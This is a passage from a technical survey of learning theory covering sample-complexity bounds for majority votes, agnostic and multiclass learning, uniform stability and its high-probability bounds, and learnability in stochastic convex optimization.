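(E[Z^q])^(1/q) ≤ 62,400 · (d + q)/m.

**Markov's inequality.** Adding the three overlaps and substituting m = n/3 bounds the q-th root of E[R(vote)^q] by 561,600(d + q)/n. Markov's inequality, applied to the q-th power of the risk, shows that the risk exceeds e times this value with probability at most e^(−q). Taking q to be ln(1/δ), rounded up, gives

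R(vote) ≤ 10⁷ · (d + ln(1/δ))/n

with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof still uses uniform convergence, because it applies the VC bound, which holds for every set in the class at once, to the data that fall in G, for many choices of G. The resulting logarithms disappear in the integral. The prefix method does not need a uniform bound.

### What the constant means

For d = 10 and 99% confidence, the bound for three classifiers is about 146 million divided by n. It is vacuous below 146 million examples, and guaranteeing 5% error requires 2.9 billion. For the same guarantee, the uniform convergence bound for a single ERM classifier requires about 4,900 examples, and the bound for the vote over prefixes requires 2,950. The ERM bound is asymptotically larger than the three-classifier bound by only a logarithmic factor, so the three-classifier bound becomes smaller only when n has more than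 two million digits.

The theorem therefore determines how the sample size grows with d, ε and δ, but it gives little guidance on which learner to use on a given dataset. The constant comes from loose bounds in the proof. The learner needs only three runs of ERM.

Rawal and Zhivotovskiy report that they used a language model to find a shorter proof. Rawal found the first proof, which was longer and sorted the conditional probabilities by powers of two. For that proof, they used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro only to check intermediate calculations and search for local simplifications. They then compressed the proof into a prompt with a few hints and ran the model on it many times. One run led to the shorter recursion through M_k, which they simplified, checked and wrote up. In an informal test in June 2026, neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 produced a complete proof from the problem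 statement alone.

### Noisy labels at every level of error

A majority vote can have twice the average risk of its voters. This is harmless when the best possible risk is zero, but if the best predictor in H errs on 30% of examples, a factor of two makes the guarantee useless. Write L* for the lowest risk in H. In August 2026 Mathiasen and colleagues constructed a learner that satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

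R ≤ L* + C · ( √(L*(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n ),

where C is a constant. Lower bounds by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi show that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor at any fixed L*. At L* = 0 it is the realizable rate, and when L* is a fixed fraction it is the usual agnostic rate.

ERM falls short between these extremes as well. In its bound, the part of the square root that depends on d carries an extra factor ln(1/L*), and the d in the last term carries a factor ln(n/d). An earlier improper learner by Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy had the right square root but an extra ln⁵(n/d) in the last term. With d = 10, n = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and all constants set to 1, the excess risk compares as follows:

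| Best risk in the class, L* | Optimal learner | ERM bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15% | 0.74% |
| 1% | 0.53% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 2.2% | 3.0% |

The advantage shrinks as the noise grows. The true constant in the theorem is in the hundreds of millions, so the table shows only how the two rates differ.

The proof begins with a leave-one-out bound. Noisy labels need not match any predictor in H, so the one-inclusion graph must now contain all 2ⁿ labelings of n points. Let ρ be the number of errors that the best predictor in H makes on a given labeling. Long had directed the edges in 1999 so that at most 15(d + ρ) arrows, up to rounding, leave each labeling, which would give a risk near 15L*. Mathiasen and colleagues reduce the count to

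ρ + 120√(dρ) + 7,202d.

Their construction puts each point into a random subset with probability one half and fits the best predictor in H to the labels in the subset. If two labelings differ only at a point outside the subset, the fit is the same for both, so it errs at that point for exactly one of them. These labelings are the two ends of an edge, and the probability of an error at the point, given that it is outside the subset, divides the edge between them. The total share of a labeling is the number of errors that such fits make on held-out points, which is at most ρ plus a Rademacher term. Hall's theorem then uses the shares to assign an arrow to each edge. Bounding the Rademacher term by chaining is the only step that uses the VC dimension.

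The learner averages these predictions over prefixes of the sample, giving each object a score between −1 and 1. When L* is small, the losses vary little, so the variance in the martingale inequality is small and the confidence term shrinks with L*.

To turn the score into a label without losing a factor of two, the learner predicts 1 when the score exceeds a threshold. The average risk over a random threshold equals the risk of the score, so some threshold does at least as well. The learner picks a threshold by ERM on held-out data, which requires uniform convergence only over the one-parameter family of thresholds. The learner does not need to know L* or δ in advance, but it is impractical because it must direct the edges of a graph with 2ⁿ vertices.

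### Fixed labels that no predictor in the class matches

Agnostic learning needs more examples partly because labels can be random even when the object is known. Ben-David and colleagues study the case in which a fixed function, not necessarily in H, determines every label. Define the diameter K of a class as the largest number of points on which two of its members disagree. If K is infinite, the number of examples needed is still of order 1/ε², as Ben-David and Urner showed in 2014. For finite K, their 2014 bound was of order K/ε. The new bound by Ben-David and colleagues is of order K^(1/3) · d^(2/3)/ε for a fixed δ, up to logarithmic factors, and is the best possible for some classes. For K = 1,000, d = 1 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2014 bound gives 100,000 examples, the bound for a general agnostic learner gives 10,000, and the new bound gives 1,000.

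The learner runs ERM and then overrides its output on every training object with the label it saw there. A hard case shows where the cube root comes from. Let two predictors disagree on K rare points of total probability q, and let the true labels favour one of them by a margin γ. Choosing the wrong one costs about qγ, so set q = ε/γ. The learner fails if two things hold:

- It has seen too few of the rare points to memorize its way out of the loss, which means nq is below about γK.
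- It has seen too few to tell which predictor the labels favour, which means nq is below about 1/γ².

Both hold while n is below γ²K/ε and 1/(γε). These limits coincide at γ = K^(−1/3), where each equals K^(1/3)/ε.

### Predictors with gaps, and many labels

In a partial concept class, a predictor may be undefined at some points, and an undefined answer counts as an error. For example, a halfspace that is undefined near its boundary expresses a margin assumption. ERM can fail completely on partial classes. Suppose the class consists of all functions that equal 1 on a finite set and are undefined elsewhere, and every true label is 1. The function defined only on the training objects makes no training errors, but its risk is 1 under a continuous distribution. The class has VC dimension 0, and always predicting 1 gives zero risk.

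In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, Zou (2026) proved that order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples suffice for every partial class, which removes a factor of ln²(d/ε) from the earlier bound. The learner does not use the one-inclusion graph. To predict a hidden label, it flips each training label with a probability β drawn uniformly from 0 to 1/2. It then finds the fewest errors that any predictor in the class makes when the hidden label is −1 and when it is +1, and averages the difference between the two counts over many rounds of random flips.

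The analysis follows the expected minimum number of errors on the whole sample as β rises from 0 to 1/2. At β = 0, this is the minimum on the true labels. At β = 1/2, the labels are random signs, and a version of Rademacher complexity gives the expected minimum. In between, the learner's predictions add up to the derivative of the expected minimum. Integrating that derivative shows that the leave-one-out error equals the best empirical risk plus half the complexity. Prefix averaging and a held-out threshold complete the learner, as in the construction of Mathiasen and colleagues. Zou discloses that OpenAI's ChatGPT-6 Astra produced the first draft of the paper in mid-October 2026, and later simplified it with a technique from new work by Alon, Hanneke and others.

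With many labels, ERM can fail even when every predictor is defined everywhere. For each set A of objects, let h_A give the label "A" to the members of A and "none" to everything else. If every true label is "none", ERM may choose the h_A for which A contains all objects outside the sample. This predictor makes no training errors, but its risk is 1 under a continuous distribution. A learner that predicts "none" unless the sample contains another label needs only ln(1/δ)/ε examples, because any other label identifies the function. For some classes, no proper learner succeeds with any number of examples, as *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (Cohen, Erez et al., 2025) recounts.

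The DS dimension d_DS determines which classes are learnable, but the best general bound for the realizable setting grew like d_DS^1.5. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026) showed that the guarantee for the vote over prefixes holds with d_DS in place of d, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. The missing step was a 2014 conjecture by Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz that the one-inclusion graph on a set W of labelings has a total edge count of at most a constant times d_DS · |W|. With many labels, an edge joins all the labelings in W that agree everywhere except at one point, and an edge of size s counts as s − 1.

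Pabbaraju's proof of the conjecture, with constant 1, is a short piece of linear algebra. If the labels are written as numbers, a product of powers of the labels at some of the points is a function on W. Hanneke and others showed in 2026 that products involving at most d_DS points span all functions on W, so |W| of them form a basis. A basis product that does not involve point i is constant along every edge in direction i, so there are at most as many of these products as there are edges in direction i. At least |W| minus that number of basis products therefore involve point i. This difference is the count of the edges in direction i, where an edge with k elements counts k − 1 times. No basis product involves more than d_DS points, so summing over all points bounds the total count by d_DS · |W|.

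In the agnostic setting, Pabbaraju's bound and a result of Cohen and colleagues together give the PAC model the same rate as the transductive model, d_DS/n + √(d_N/n), up to logarithmic factors, where d_N is the Natarajan dimension. The learner behind Cohen and colleagues' result uses about d_DS/ε examples to narrow the possibly infinite set of labels to a short list for each object, and about d_N/ε² to choose a label from the list. For d_N = 1 and d_DS = 100, and ignoring δ, constants and logarithms, the two steps need the same number of examples at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.001, choosing from the list takes ten times as many examples as building it.

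## Uniform stability: bounding the gap by sensitivity to one example

A guarantee can also come from the learning algorithm alone, whatever class it searches. A learner A is uniformly stable with parameter β if replacing one training example never changes its loss at any point by more than β. In symbols, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example, and for every z,

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ β.

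Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced this condition in 2002. It involves no distribution, so it must hold even for samples that almost never occur.

Assume losses lie between 0 and 1. Replacing the n examples one at a time turns any sample into any other, so the loss at a given point varies by at most nβ over all samples. A learner with β far below 1/n therefore hardly uses its data. The zero-one loss of a deterministic classifier at a point is either 0 or 1, so if β is below 1, that loss never changes and the learner outputs the same classifier for every sample. Uniform stability is instead useful for real-valued losses, such as the squared error, and for classifiers that randomize their answers.

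### The swap identity

Let z′₁, …, z′ₙ be fresh examples, and write S⁽ⁱ⁾ for the sample S with zᵢ replaced by z′ᵢ. Since z′ᵢ is independent of S, the expected risk E[R(A(S))] equals E[ℓ(A(S), z′ᵢ)] for every i. The expected training error is the average over i of E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)], where the test point zᵢ is also a training example.

Now exchange the names of zᵢ and z′ᵢ. Both are independent draws from D, so the expectation does not change, but S becomes S⁽ⁱ⁾:

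E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)] = E[ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′ᵢ)].

Subtracting the training error from the risk gives

E[R(A(S)) − R̂(A(S))] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ ℓ(A(S), z′ᵢ) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′ᵢ) ].

Each term on the right compares the loss at z′ᵢ after training without that point to the loss there after training with it. The expected generalization gap is therefore the average effect on the loss at a test point of putting that point into the training sample. For a uniformly stable learner, every term is at most β in absolute value, and so is the expected gap.

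Like the leave-one-out argument, this proof uses only symmetry, so it needs no concentration inequality and does not depend on the size of H. The identity also holds for unstable learners. For example, when every label is 1 and the memorizing learner answers 0 on unseen points, each term is 1 − 0, so the gap is 1.

When the learner averages vectors, we can compute both the stability bound and the exact expected gap. Let each example be a vector z of length at most B, with loss ½‖z − h‖². The learner minimizes the average loss plus (λ/2)‖h‖², so it outputs the sample mean divided by 1 + λ. Zhang, in *Algorithmic Stability*, shows that β is at most 6B²/((1+λ)n). In the swap identity, the terms in ‖h‖² cancel on average, which leaves E[z′ᵢ·(z′ᵢ − zᵢ)]/((1+λ)n). The expected gap is therefore exactly σ²/((1+λ)n), where σ² is the expected squared distance of z from its mean, so it shrinks as n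 or λ grows.

The identity also shows that a learner that fits noisy labels perfectly cannot be stable. Suppose the labels are so noisy that every predictor has a risk of at least 0.1. If the learner still has zero training error, its expected gap is at least 0.1, so β is at least 0.1 however large n is.

### Regularized empirical risk minimization

Many convex learning problems become stable when we add a penalty to the empirical risk. Let a vector w in some convex set describe the predictor. Suppose the loss is convex in w and changes by at most G‖w − w′‖ between w and w′. The learner minimizes

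F_S(w) = R̂(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The penalty makes F_S strongly convex, which means that at distance r from its minimizer, F_S exceeds its minimum by at least λr²/2. Let w be the minimizer for S and w′ the minimizer for S′, which has z′ᵢ in place of zᵢ. Strong convexity gives two inequalities:

F_S(w′) − F_S(w) ≥ (λ/2)‖w − w′‖² and F_S′(w) − F_S′(w′) ≥ (λ/2)‖w − w′‖².

Add them. On the left, everything cancels except the losses on the two examples that differ:

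λ‖w − w′‖² ≤ (1/n) · [ ℓ(w′, zᵢ) − ℓ(w, zᵢ) + ℓ(w, z′ᵢ) − ℓ(w′, z′ᵢ) ] ≤ 2G‖w − w′‖/n.

The two minimizers are therefore at most 2G/(λn) apart, and the loss at any point changes by at most

β = 2G²/(λn).

A larger λ makes the learner more stable but pulls it away from the best fit. To balance the two, take G = 1 and let w* be the best vector of length at most 1. The swap identity bounds the expected risk of the learned vector by its expected training error plus β. That training error is at most the minimum of F_S, which is at most F_S(w*). Taking expectations,

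E[R(A(S))] ≤ R(w*) + λ/2 + 2/(λn).

With λ = 2/√n, the excess risk is at most 2/√n on average, and β = 1/√n. For 10,000 examples, this bound on the excess risk is two percentage points in any number of dimensions. Feldman and Vondrák (2019) state in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* that the best bound from uniform convergence on several standard convex problems is worse by a factor of the square root of the dimension.

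### Stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly picks a training example at random and moves w a small step against the gradient of the loss on that example. Hardt, Recht and Singer showed in 2016 that SGD is uniformly stable when the loss is convex and L-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most L‖w − w′‖ between w and w′.

The argument runs SGD on S and on S′ from the same starting point with the same random picks, and follows the distance between the two weight vectors. Usually both runs pick an example that the samples share. If the step size η is at most 2/L, such a step cannot increase the distance. Convexity makes the difference between the two gradients pull the vectors together, and the limit on the step size prevents them from overshooting. With probability 1/n, both runs pick the example that differs. Each vector then moves by at most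 ηG, so the distance grows by at most 2ηG. After T steps with sizes η₁, …, η_T, the expected distance is at most (2G/n) Σηₜ, and therefore

β ≤ (2G²/n) · (η₁ + … + η_T).

Here β bounds the change in the average loss over the random picks. With G = 1, one pass of n steps of size 1/(2√n) gives β = 1/√n, the same value as for the regularized learner. Ten passes at the same step size make β ten times as large, so stopping early gives a smaller bound.

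The proof covers SGD runs that stop long before they get close to the minimum of the empirical risk. It requires convexity because a gradient step on a nonconvex loss can push two nearby vectors apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, cautions that the worst-case condition can be too strong for large nonconvex models.

### Why McDiarmid's inequality loses a factor of √n

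The swap identity controls only the average gap. Anyone who trains many times and keeps the run with the lowest training error needs a bound that holds for nearly every sample. Markov's inequality does not apply to the gap because the gap can be negative.

To see what a high-probability bound must control, write f_S(z) for the loss ℓ(A(S), z), and f̄(z) for its average over all training samples. The gap is the sum of two parts:

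- stability error: E_z[f_S(z) − f̄(z)] − (1/n) Σᵢ (f_S(zᵢ) − f̄(zᵢ))
- sampling error: E_z[f̄(z)] − (1/n) Σᵢ f̄(zᵢ)

The function f̄ does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. A learner that ignores its data has this error even though β = 0, so some concentration argument is unavoidable. Research since 2002 has mostly concerned the stability error.

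Bousquet and Elisseeff applied McDiarmid's inequality to the whole gap. Replacing one example changes the risk by at most β. It changes the training error by at most β through the new predictor and by at most 1/n through the new example. The gap therefore changes by at most 2β + 1/n, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(A(S)) − R̂(A(S)) ≤ β + (2β + 1/n) · √(n ln(1/δ)/2).

The stability term is of order β√(n ln(1/δ)), √n times the bound on the average gap. At β = 1/√n, the value that balances the regularized learner, the bound is at least 1 for every n.

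The loss comes from the constant 2β in McDiarmid's condition. Replacing one example can shift the stability error by that much only if the resulting changes in loss on the other n − 1 examples mostly have the same sign, and usually they nearly cancel. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, make this precise with one variable per example:

gᵢ = E_{z′ᵢ}[ R(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾)) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ) ].

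For each gᵢ, the learner trains with zᵢ replaced by a fresh example, and zᵢ serves as a test point. By stability, the average of the gᵢ is within 2β of the gap. Each gᵢ has mean zero given the other examples, because the learner has not seen zᵢ. Replacing any other example zⱼ changes gᵢ by at most 2β.

These properties make the gᵢ almost uncorrelated. Let gᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ be the value of gᵢ after we redraw zⱼ. Then for i ≠ j,

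E[gᵢgⱼ] = E[ (gᵢ − gᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)(gⱼ − gⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) ] ≤ 4β².

The equality holds because each of the three extra products contains a factor that averages to zero over an example on which the other factor does not depend. The variance of each gᵢ is at most 1/4, since its range is at most 1 when the other examples are fixed. Adding up all pairs gives

√E[gap²] ≤ 2β + √(4β² + 1/(4n)).

The gap is thus typically of order β + 1/√n, with no factor of √n on β. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2018) first proved a bound of this order. Applying Markov's inequality to the squared gap, as in the proof of Chebyshev's inequality, gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ and is larger by a factor of 1/√δ.

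### From √β to β ln n

Feldman and Vondrák also proved in 2018 that the stability term is at most of order √(β ln(1/δ)). They used a technique from differential privacy, a form of stability for randomized algorithms. They took many independent copies of the gap and showed that a procedure can stably select one that is nearly the largest, which limits its average size.

Their 2019 paper contains a simpler proof of a bound of the same order. The proof divides the sample into blocks of m examples, so the gap is the average, over the blocks, of the difference between the risk and the block's mean loss. With all other examples fixed, the learner is a β-stable function of the block, so McDiarmid's inequality bounds that block's difference by about (β√m + 1/√m)·√ln(1/δ). A smaller block reduces the first term, which contains McDiarmid's extra factor √m, but increases the second, the sampling error.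 Choosing m = 1/β gives 2√β·√ln(1/δ), and averaging over the blocks does not make this bound worse.

In 2019, Feldman and Vondrák repeated this reduction over about log n levels, trimming the range of the losses at each one, and reduced the stability term to β ln n · ln(n/δ). For the regularized learner, this gives an excess risk of order ln(n/δ)/√n with high probability, which settled a conjecture of Shalev-Shwartz and others. Feldman and Vondrák also extended the guarantee to SGD, which picks examples at random, by showing that its stability for one sequence of picks is concentrated near the average over sequences.

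Bousquet and colleagues shortened the proof and improved the term to β ln n · ln(1/δ). Like Rawal and Zhivotovskiy with majority votes, they bound high moments and then apply Markov's inequality. This turns a p-th moment norm (E|X|ᵖ)^(1/p) of order ap into a bound of order a·ln(1/δ). To bound the moments of the sum of the gᵢ, they average each gᵢ over the other examples in a block around i, and double the block until it contains the whole sample. Each doubling contributes a term of order pnβ, and there are about log₂ n doublings. They asked whether the ln n factor was necessary.

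### Removing the last logarithm

It was not. In August 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that for every p ≥ 2 the p-th moment norm of the gap is at most 33pβ + √(2p/n). With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is therefore at most

e · ( 33β ln(e²/δ) + √(2 ln(e²/δ)/n) ).

The proof starts from the same variables gᵢ and subtracts from each its mean given zᵢ. These means are independent, and McDiarmid's inequality bounds their sum by a term of order √(pn). The remainders hᵢ have mean zero given zᵢ, and also given all the other examples. It remains to show that the p-th moment norm of F = Σhᵢ is of order pnb, where replacing any other example changes hᵢ by at most b = 2β.

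Suppose first that each example is just a fair random sign εᵢ. It is enough to find a constant c for which E[e^(t|F|)] stays below a fixed number when t = c/(nb), because an exponential moment controls all the others. For small x, eˣ is at most √(1 + 2x) · e^(4x²). Applying this to every thᵢ and then using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds E[e^(tF)] by the product of the square roots of

E[ ∏ᵢ(1 + 2thᵢ) ] and E[ e^(8t²H²) ], where H² = Σhᵢ².

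The same bound with −t in place of t covers negative values of F.

McDiarmid's inequality bounds the second expectation. Flipping the sign εⱼ changes each of the other hᵢ by at most b and leaves |hⱼ| unchanged, so H changes by at most b√n. With n signs, H deviates from its mean by about nb, and the mean is at most nb/2. Both are of an order that the proof allows. McDiarmid's inequality was loose when Bousquet and Elisseeff applied it to the gap, but here it loses only a constant factor.

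In the first expectation, each factor 1 + 2thᵢ of the product has the form 1 + εᵢaᵢ, where aᵢ depends only on the other signs, is at most c in absolute value, and changes by at most 2c/n when one of them flips. If the aᵢ were constants, the product would have mean 1. In general, let the uᵢ be drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 1, and consider the map that sends each vector x of n signs to the vector whose i-th sign is +1 if uᵢ ≤ aᵢ(x) and −1 otherwise. This map leaves x fixed with probability ∏ᵢ[(1 + xᵢaᵢ(x))/2]. Summing over all 2ⁿ vectors shows that the expected product equals the expected number of fixed points.

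It remains to show that there are rarely many fixed points. If x is a fixed point, a vector y that differs from x in s places can also be one only if, at each of those places, uᵢ falls between aᵢ(x) and aᵢ(y). That interval has length at most 2c(s − 1)/n, so the probability is roughly (cs/n)ˢ. There are at most (en/s)ˢ such vectors y, and the powers of n cancel when we multiply this count by the probability. Summing over s gives a convergent series that does not depend on n, whereas the sum over doublings had log₂ n equal terms.

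To extend the argument from signs to arbitrary examples, the proof pairs each zᵢ with an independent copy and uses a fair sign to select which of the two enters the sample. Given the pairs, everything is a function of n signs. This randomization breaks the condition that each hᵢ has mean zero given zᵢ, and two more uses of McDiarmid's inequality bound the correction.

In November 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, gave a different proof with a sharper sampling term. With probability at least 1 − δ,

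gap ≤ 84β ln(e²/δ) + 2√(V ln(e²/δ)/n) + 4 ln(e²/δ)/n,

where V is the variance of the learned predictor's loss on a new example. The argument for the stability error uses Chebyshev's inequality and interpolation between moments, without McDiarmid's inequality. Bernstein's inequality handles the sampling error. If β and the risk both shrink like 1/n, then for any fixed δ the bound does too. For losses that are themselves λ-strongly convex, the same paper shows that ERM has an excess risk of at most order G² ln(1/δ)/(λn), which answers a question from 2009. A 2021 result of Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy had an extra factor ln n.

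### A learner with the largest possible gap

No general bound can be of smaller order than β + 1/√n. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) constructs stable learners whose gap is of that order with constant probability. This left open whether the factor ln(1/δ) on β is necessary.

An obvious attempt to show that it is necessary fails. Give each example a random sign, let T be the sum of the signs, and let the learner lower its loss by βT on examples with a positive sign and raise it by βT on the others. The gap is βT²/n, which reaches βp when T is about √(np). This happens with probability of order e^(−p/2). But the loss must then change by β√(np), which is √p when β = 1/√n, and that is too large for a loss between 0 and 1.

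In *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (August 2026), Dewasurendra avoided this by using very many signs per example. The November paper by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen has a version that is easier to describe. Each example carries a list of fair random signs whose length is exponential in n. For each position in the list, the learner counts the training examples with a plus sign there. If the count exceeds about 3n/4, the learner lowers its loss on every example with a plus sign in that position by β/2 for each count above the threshold, up to a cap. Replacing one example changes each count by at most 1, so the loss moves by at most β/2.

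The list is long enough that some position exceeds the threshold by r with probability at least 1/(64 · 8^(r−1)). When this happens, at least three quarters of the training examples get the reduced loss, but only half of new examples do. The gap is then at least βr/8 until the cap takes effect. Each additional count adds β/8 to this lower bound and makes the event at most about eight times less likely, which gives the linear dependence on ln(1/δ).

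With two small additions to the loss, this gives a single learning problem in which, for every p ≥ 1,

Pr[ gap ≥ (1/256) · min(1, βp + √(p/n)) ] ≥ e^(−p).

Dewasurendra does not claim that exponentially many signs are necessary in general. The theorem concerns what follows from β alone, and a particular algorithm such as SGD may have a lighter tail.

### The bounds in numbers

The table gives the bound on the gap at β = 1/√n. The third row uses the constants stated in the 2018 paper. The constants from Bousquet and colleagues are for moments, so for their bound the table uses the same final step as the August 2026 proof. The last row uses V = 1/4, the largest possible variance. Values above 1 are vacuous.

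| Method | Stability term, up to constants | n = 10⁴, δ = 0.01 | n = 10⁶, δ = 0.01 | n = 10⁸, δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDiarmid on the whole gap (2002) | β√(n ln(1/δ)) | 3.06 | 3.04 | 5.26 |
| Second moment and Chebyshev | β/√δ | 0.41 | 0.041 | 0.41 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √(β ln(1/δ)) | 2.93 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | β ln n · ln(n/δ) | constant not stated | constant not stated | constant not stated |
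| Bousquet and colleagues | β ln n · ln(1/δ) | 86 | 12 | 3.9 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, August 2026 | β ln(1/δ) | 6.0 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, November 2026 | β ln(1/δ) | 5.6 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

At 10,000 examples, every bound with a logarithmic dependence on δ is vacuous. At a million, the two 2026 bounds are informative but still more than ten times as large as the simple second-moment bound. Because of its 1/√δ factor, the second-moment bound is worse than the November bound when δ is below about one in 75,000, as in the last column, but not otherwise.

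The older McDiarmid bound remains useful for very stable learners on modest samples. At β = 1/n and 99% confidence, it gives a bound of 4.6% for 10,000 examples, while the November bound gives 8.4%. For a million examples, they give 0.46% and 0.32%, respectively. The stability terms of the two bounds are equal at about 33,000 examples for any β.

Splitting the data can give much better bounds. The regularized learner has an expected excess risk of at most 2/√n. Training it on separate batches and choosing among the results with held-out data gives a bound that holds with high confidence. With 99% confidence, this method's excess risk is at most 24% for 10,000 examples and 2.4% for a million. For 100 million examples and δ of one in a million, it is at most 0.4%. The bounds in the table apply to the original algorithm, trained once on all the data.

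## Which problems a stable learner can solve

If the loss is convex and its slope is at most 1, regularized ERM has an expected excess risk of at most 2/√n in any number of dimensions. Some of these problems don't have uniform convergence, so a stability proof can work for them even though the classical proof fails.

### Learning without uniform convergence

In stochastic convex optimization, the learner chooses a vector w from a closed, bounded, convex set. The loss ℓ(w, z) is convex in w, and moving from w to w′ changes it by at most a constant times ‖w − w′‖. The goal is still low risk, but z need not be a labeled object. Here w has length at most 1, and the constant is 1.

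*Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) describes the problem of finding the center of a cloud of points with missing coordinates. Each example is a point x and a list of its visible coordinates. The learner picks a center w, and the loss is the distance from w to x over the visible coordinates. If x is always the origin and each coordinate is visible with probability one half, the best choice is w = 0, which has zero risk.

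With n examples and more than 2ⁿ coordinates, some coordinate is never visible in the sample with probability above 63%. The vector of length 1 along that coordinate has empirical risk 0, so ERM may output it, but its risk is 1/2 because the coordinate is visible in half of new examples. In infinitely many dimensions, such a coordinate exists with probability 1 at every sample size. Adding a small term to the loss makes the minimizer of the empirical risk unique, but its risk is still at least 0.5, while the best possible risk is at most 0.01.

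The regularized learner outputs w = 0 here because the penalty excludes v. Uniform convergence still fails, since the empirical risk of v remains 1/2 below its risk when the penalty is included. The penalty is also not equivalent to a limit r on the length of w, because λ = 2/√n works for every distribution and no fixed schedule for r does. If x is always the origin, ERM can output rv, so r must shrink to zero as n grows. If x is always the same vector of length 1, r must grow to 1.

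### How many examples ERM needs

This example needs a dimension k exponential in n, so it shows only that ERM's sample size must grow with the logarithm of k. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) raises this lower bound to linear in k. The construction starts from 2^(k/6) unit vectors, any two of which have an inner product of at most 1/2. Each example is a random set that contains each vector with probability 1/2. The loss of w is the largest inner product of w with a vector in the set, or 1/2 if that is larger.

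The zero vector always has loss 1/2, the lowest possible. If n ≤ k/6, with probability above one half, some vector v belongs to none of the n sampled sets. Its inner product with every vector in those sets is at most 1/2, so v also minimizes the empirical risk. A new set contains v with probability 1/2, and the loss is then 1, so the risk of v is 3/4, which is 1/4 above the minimum. Feldman proves similar bounds for smooth losses and for ERM with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. This penalty is not strongly convex, so the stability proof does not apply.

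In k dimensions, uniform convergence needs on the order of k/ε² examples to reach accuracy ε, while Feldman's lower bound for ERM is of order k/ε + 1/ε². Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) proved in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that the ERM lower bound is tight up to logarithmic factors. For a million dimensions and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, uniform convergence needs 10 billion examples, ERM 100 million and regularized ERM 10,000.

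In Feldman's construction, an ERM learner that chose the zero vector would succeed. But *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) shows that neither a typical minimizer nor a well-chosen one is guaranteed to generalize. It constructs a problem in 6n dimensions whose empirical risk has a unique minimizer. With probability at least one half, this minimizer has excess risk of constant order, as does every vector whose empirical risk is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum. At n = 10,000, that margin is about one millionth, ignoring constants, while regularized ERM typically stops about 0.01 above the minimum.

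Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves w against the gradient of the whole empirical risk, has the same problem if it runs too long. With n² steps of size n^(−3/2), its excess risk is of order 1/√n in any dimension. Burla and Livni show that once the number of steps times the step size reaches order n^(3/2), gradient descent can fit the sample so closely that its excess risk is constant. Large steps can also make it fail. With n steps of size about 1/√n, a standard choice for minimizing the empirical risk, it needs at least order √k examples on some problems, according to *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (2024).

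### Learnability is equivalent to stability

Vapnik's general learning setting allows any class H and any bounded loss ℓ(h, z), which covers clustering and density estimation as well as prediction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a problem in this setting is learnable if and only if some learner has two properties:

- **It nearly minimizes empirical risk.** Under every distribution, its expected training error exceeds the lowest empirical risk in the class by at most an amount that tends to zero as n grows.
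- **It is uniformly replace-one stable.** For every sample S, every choice of replacement examples and every z,

(1/n) Σᵢ |ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z) − ℓ(A(S), z)| ≤ β, where β tends to zero as n grows.

Uniform stability bounds every term in this sum, whereas replace-one stability bounds only their average. A deterministic classifier can therefore satisfy replace-one stability and still depend on its training data.

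One direction has a short proof. By the swap identity, the expected risk is at most the expected training error plus β. The training error is close to the lowest empirical risk, which is on average no higher than the best risk in the class.

Conversely, suppose the losses lie between 0 and 1 and some learner has an expected excess risk of at most r(n) under every distribution, where r(n) tends to 0. A new learner can run it on the first √n examples and ignore the rest. Replacing an ignored example doesn't change the output, so the loss changes by at most 1/√n on average over which example is replaced, and the new learner is stable. Its expected excess risk is at most r(√n). Nearly all of the sample is fresh test data for it, so its empirical risk is also close to the best risk in the class.

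It remains to show that no predictor in the class has an empirical risk much lower than the best risk in the class. Consider the uniform distribution over the n examples in the sample, and suppose the original learner is trained on m random draws from it. Because the learner succeeds under every distribution, its output has an empirical risk within r(m) of the minimum. If m is much smaller than √n, the draws rarely repeat, and without repeats they are an ordinary sample from D. The output's risk is then no lower than the best in the class, and its empirical risk on the unused examples is close to its risk. The lowest empirical risk is therefore at most slightly below the best risk. The proof needs only the variance of an average, not an exponential tail bound.

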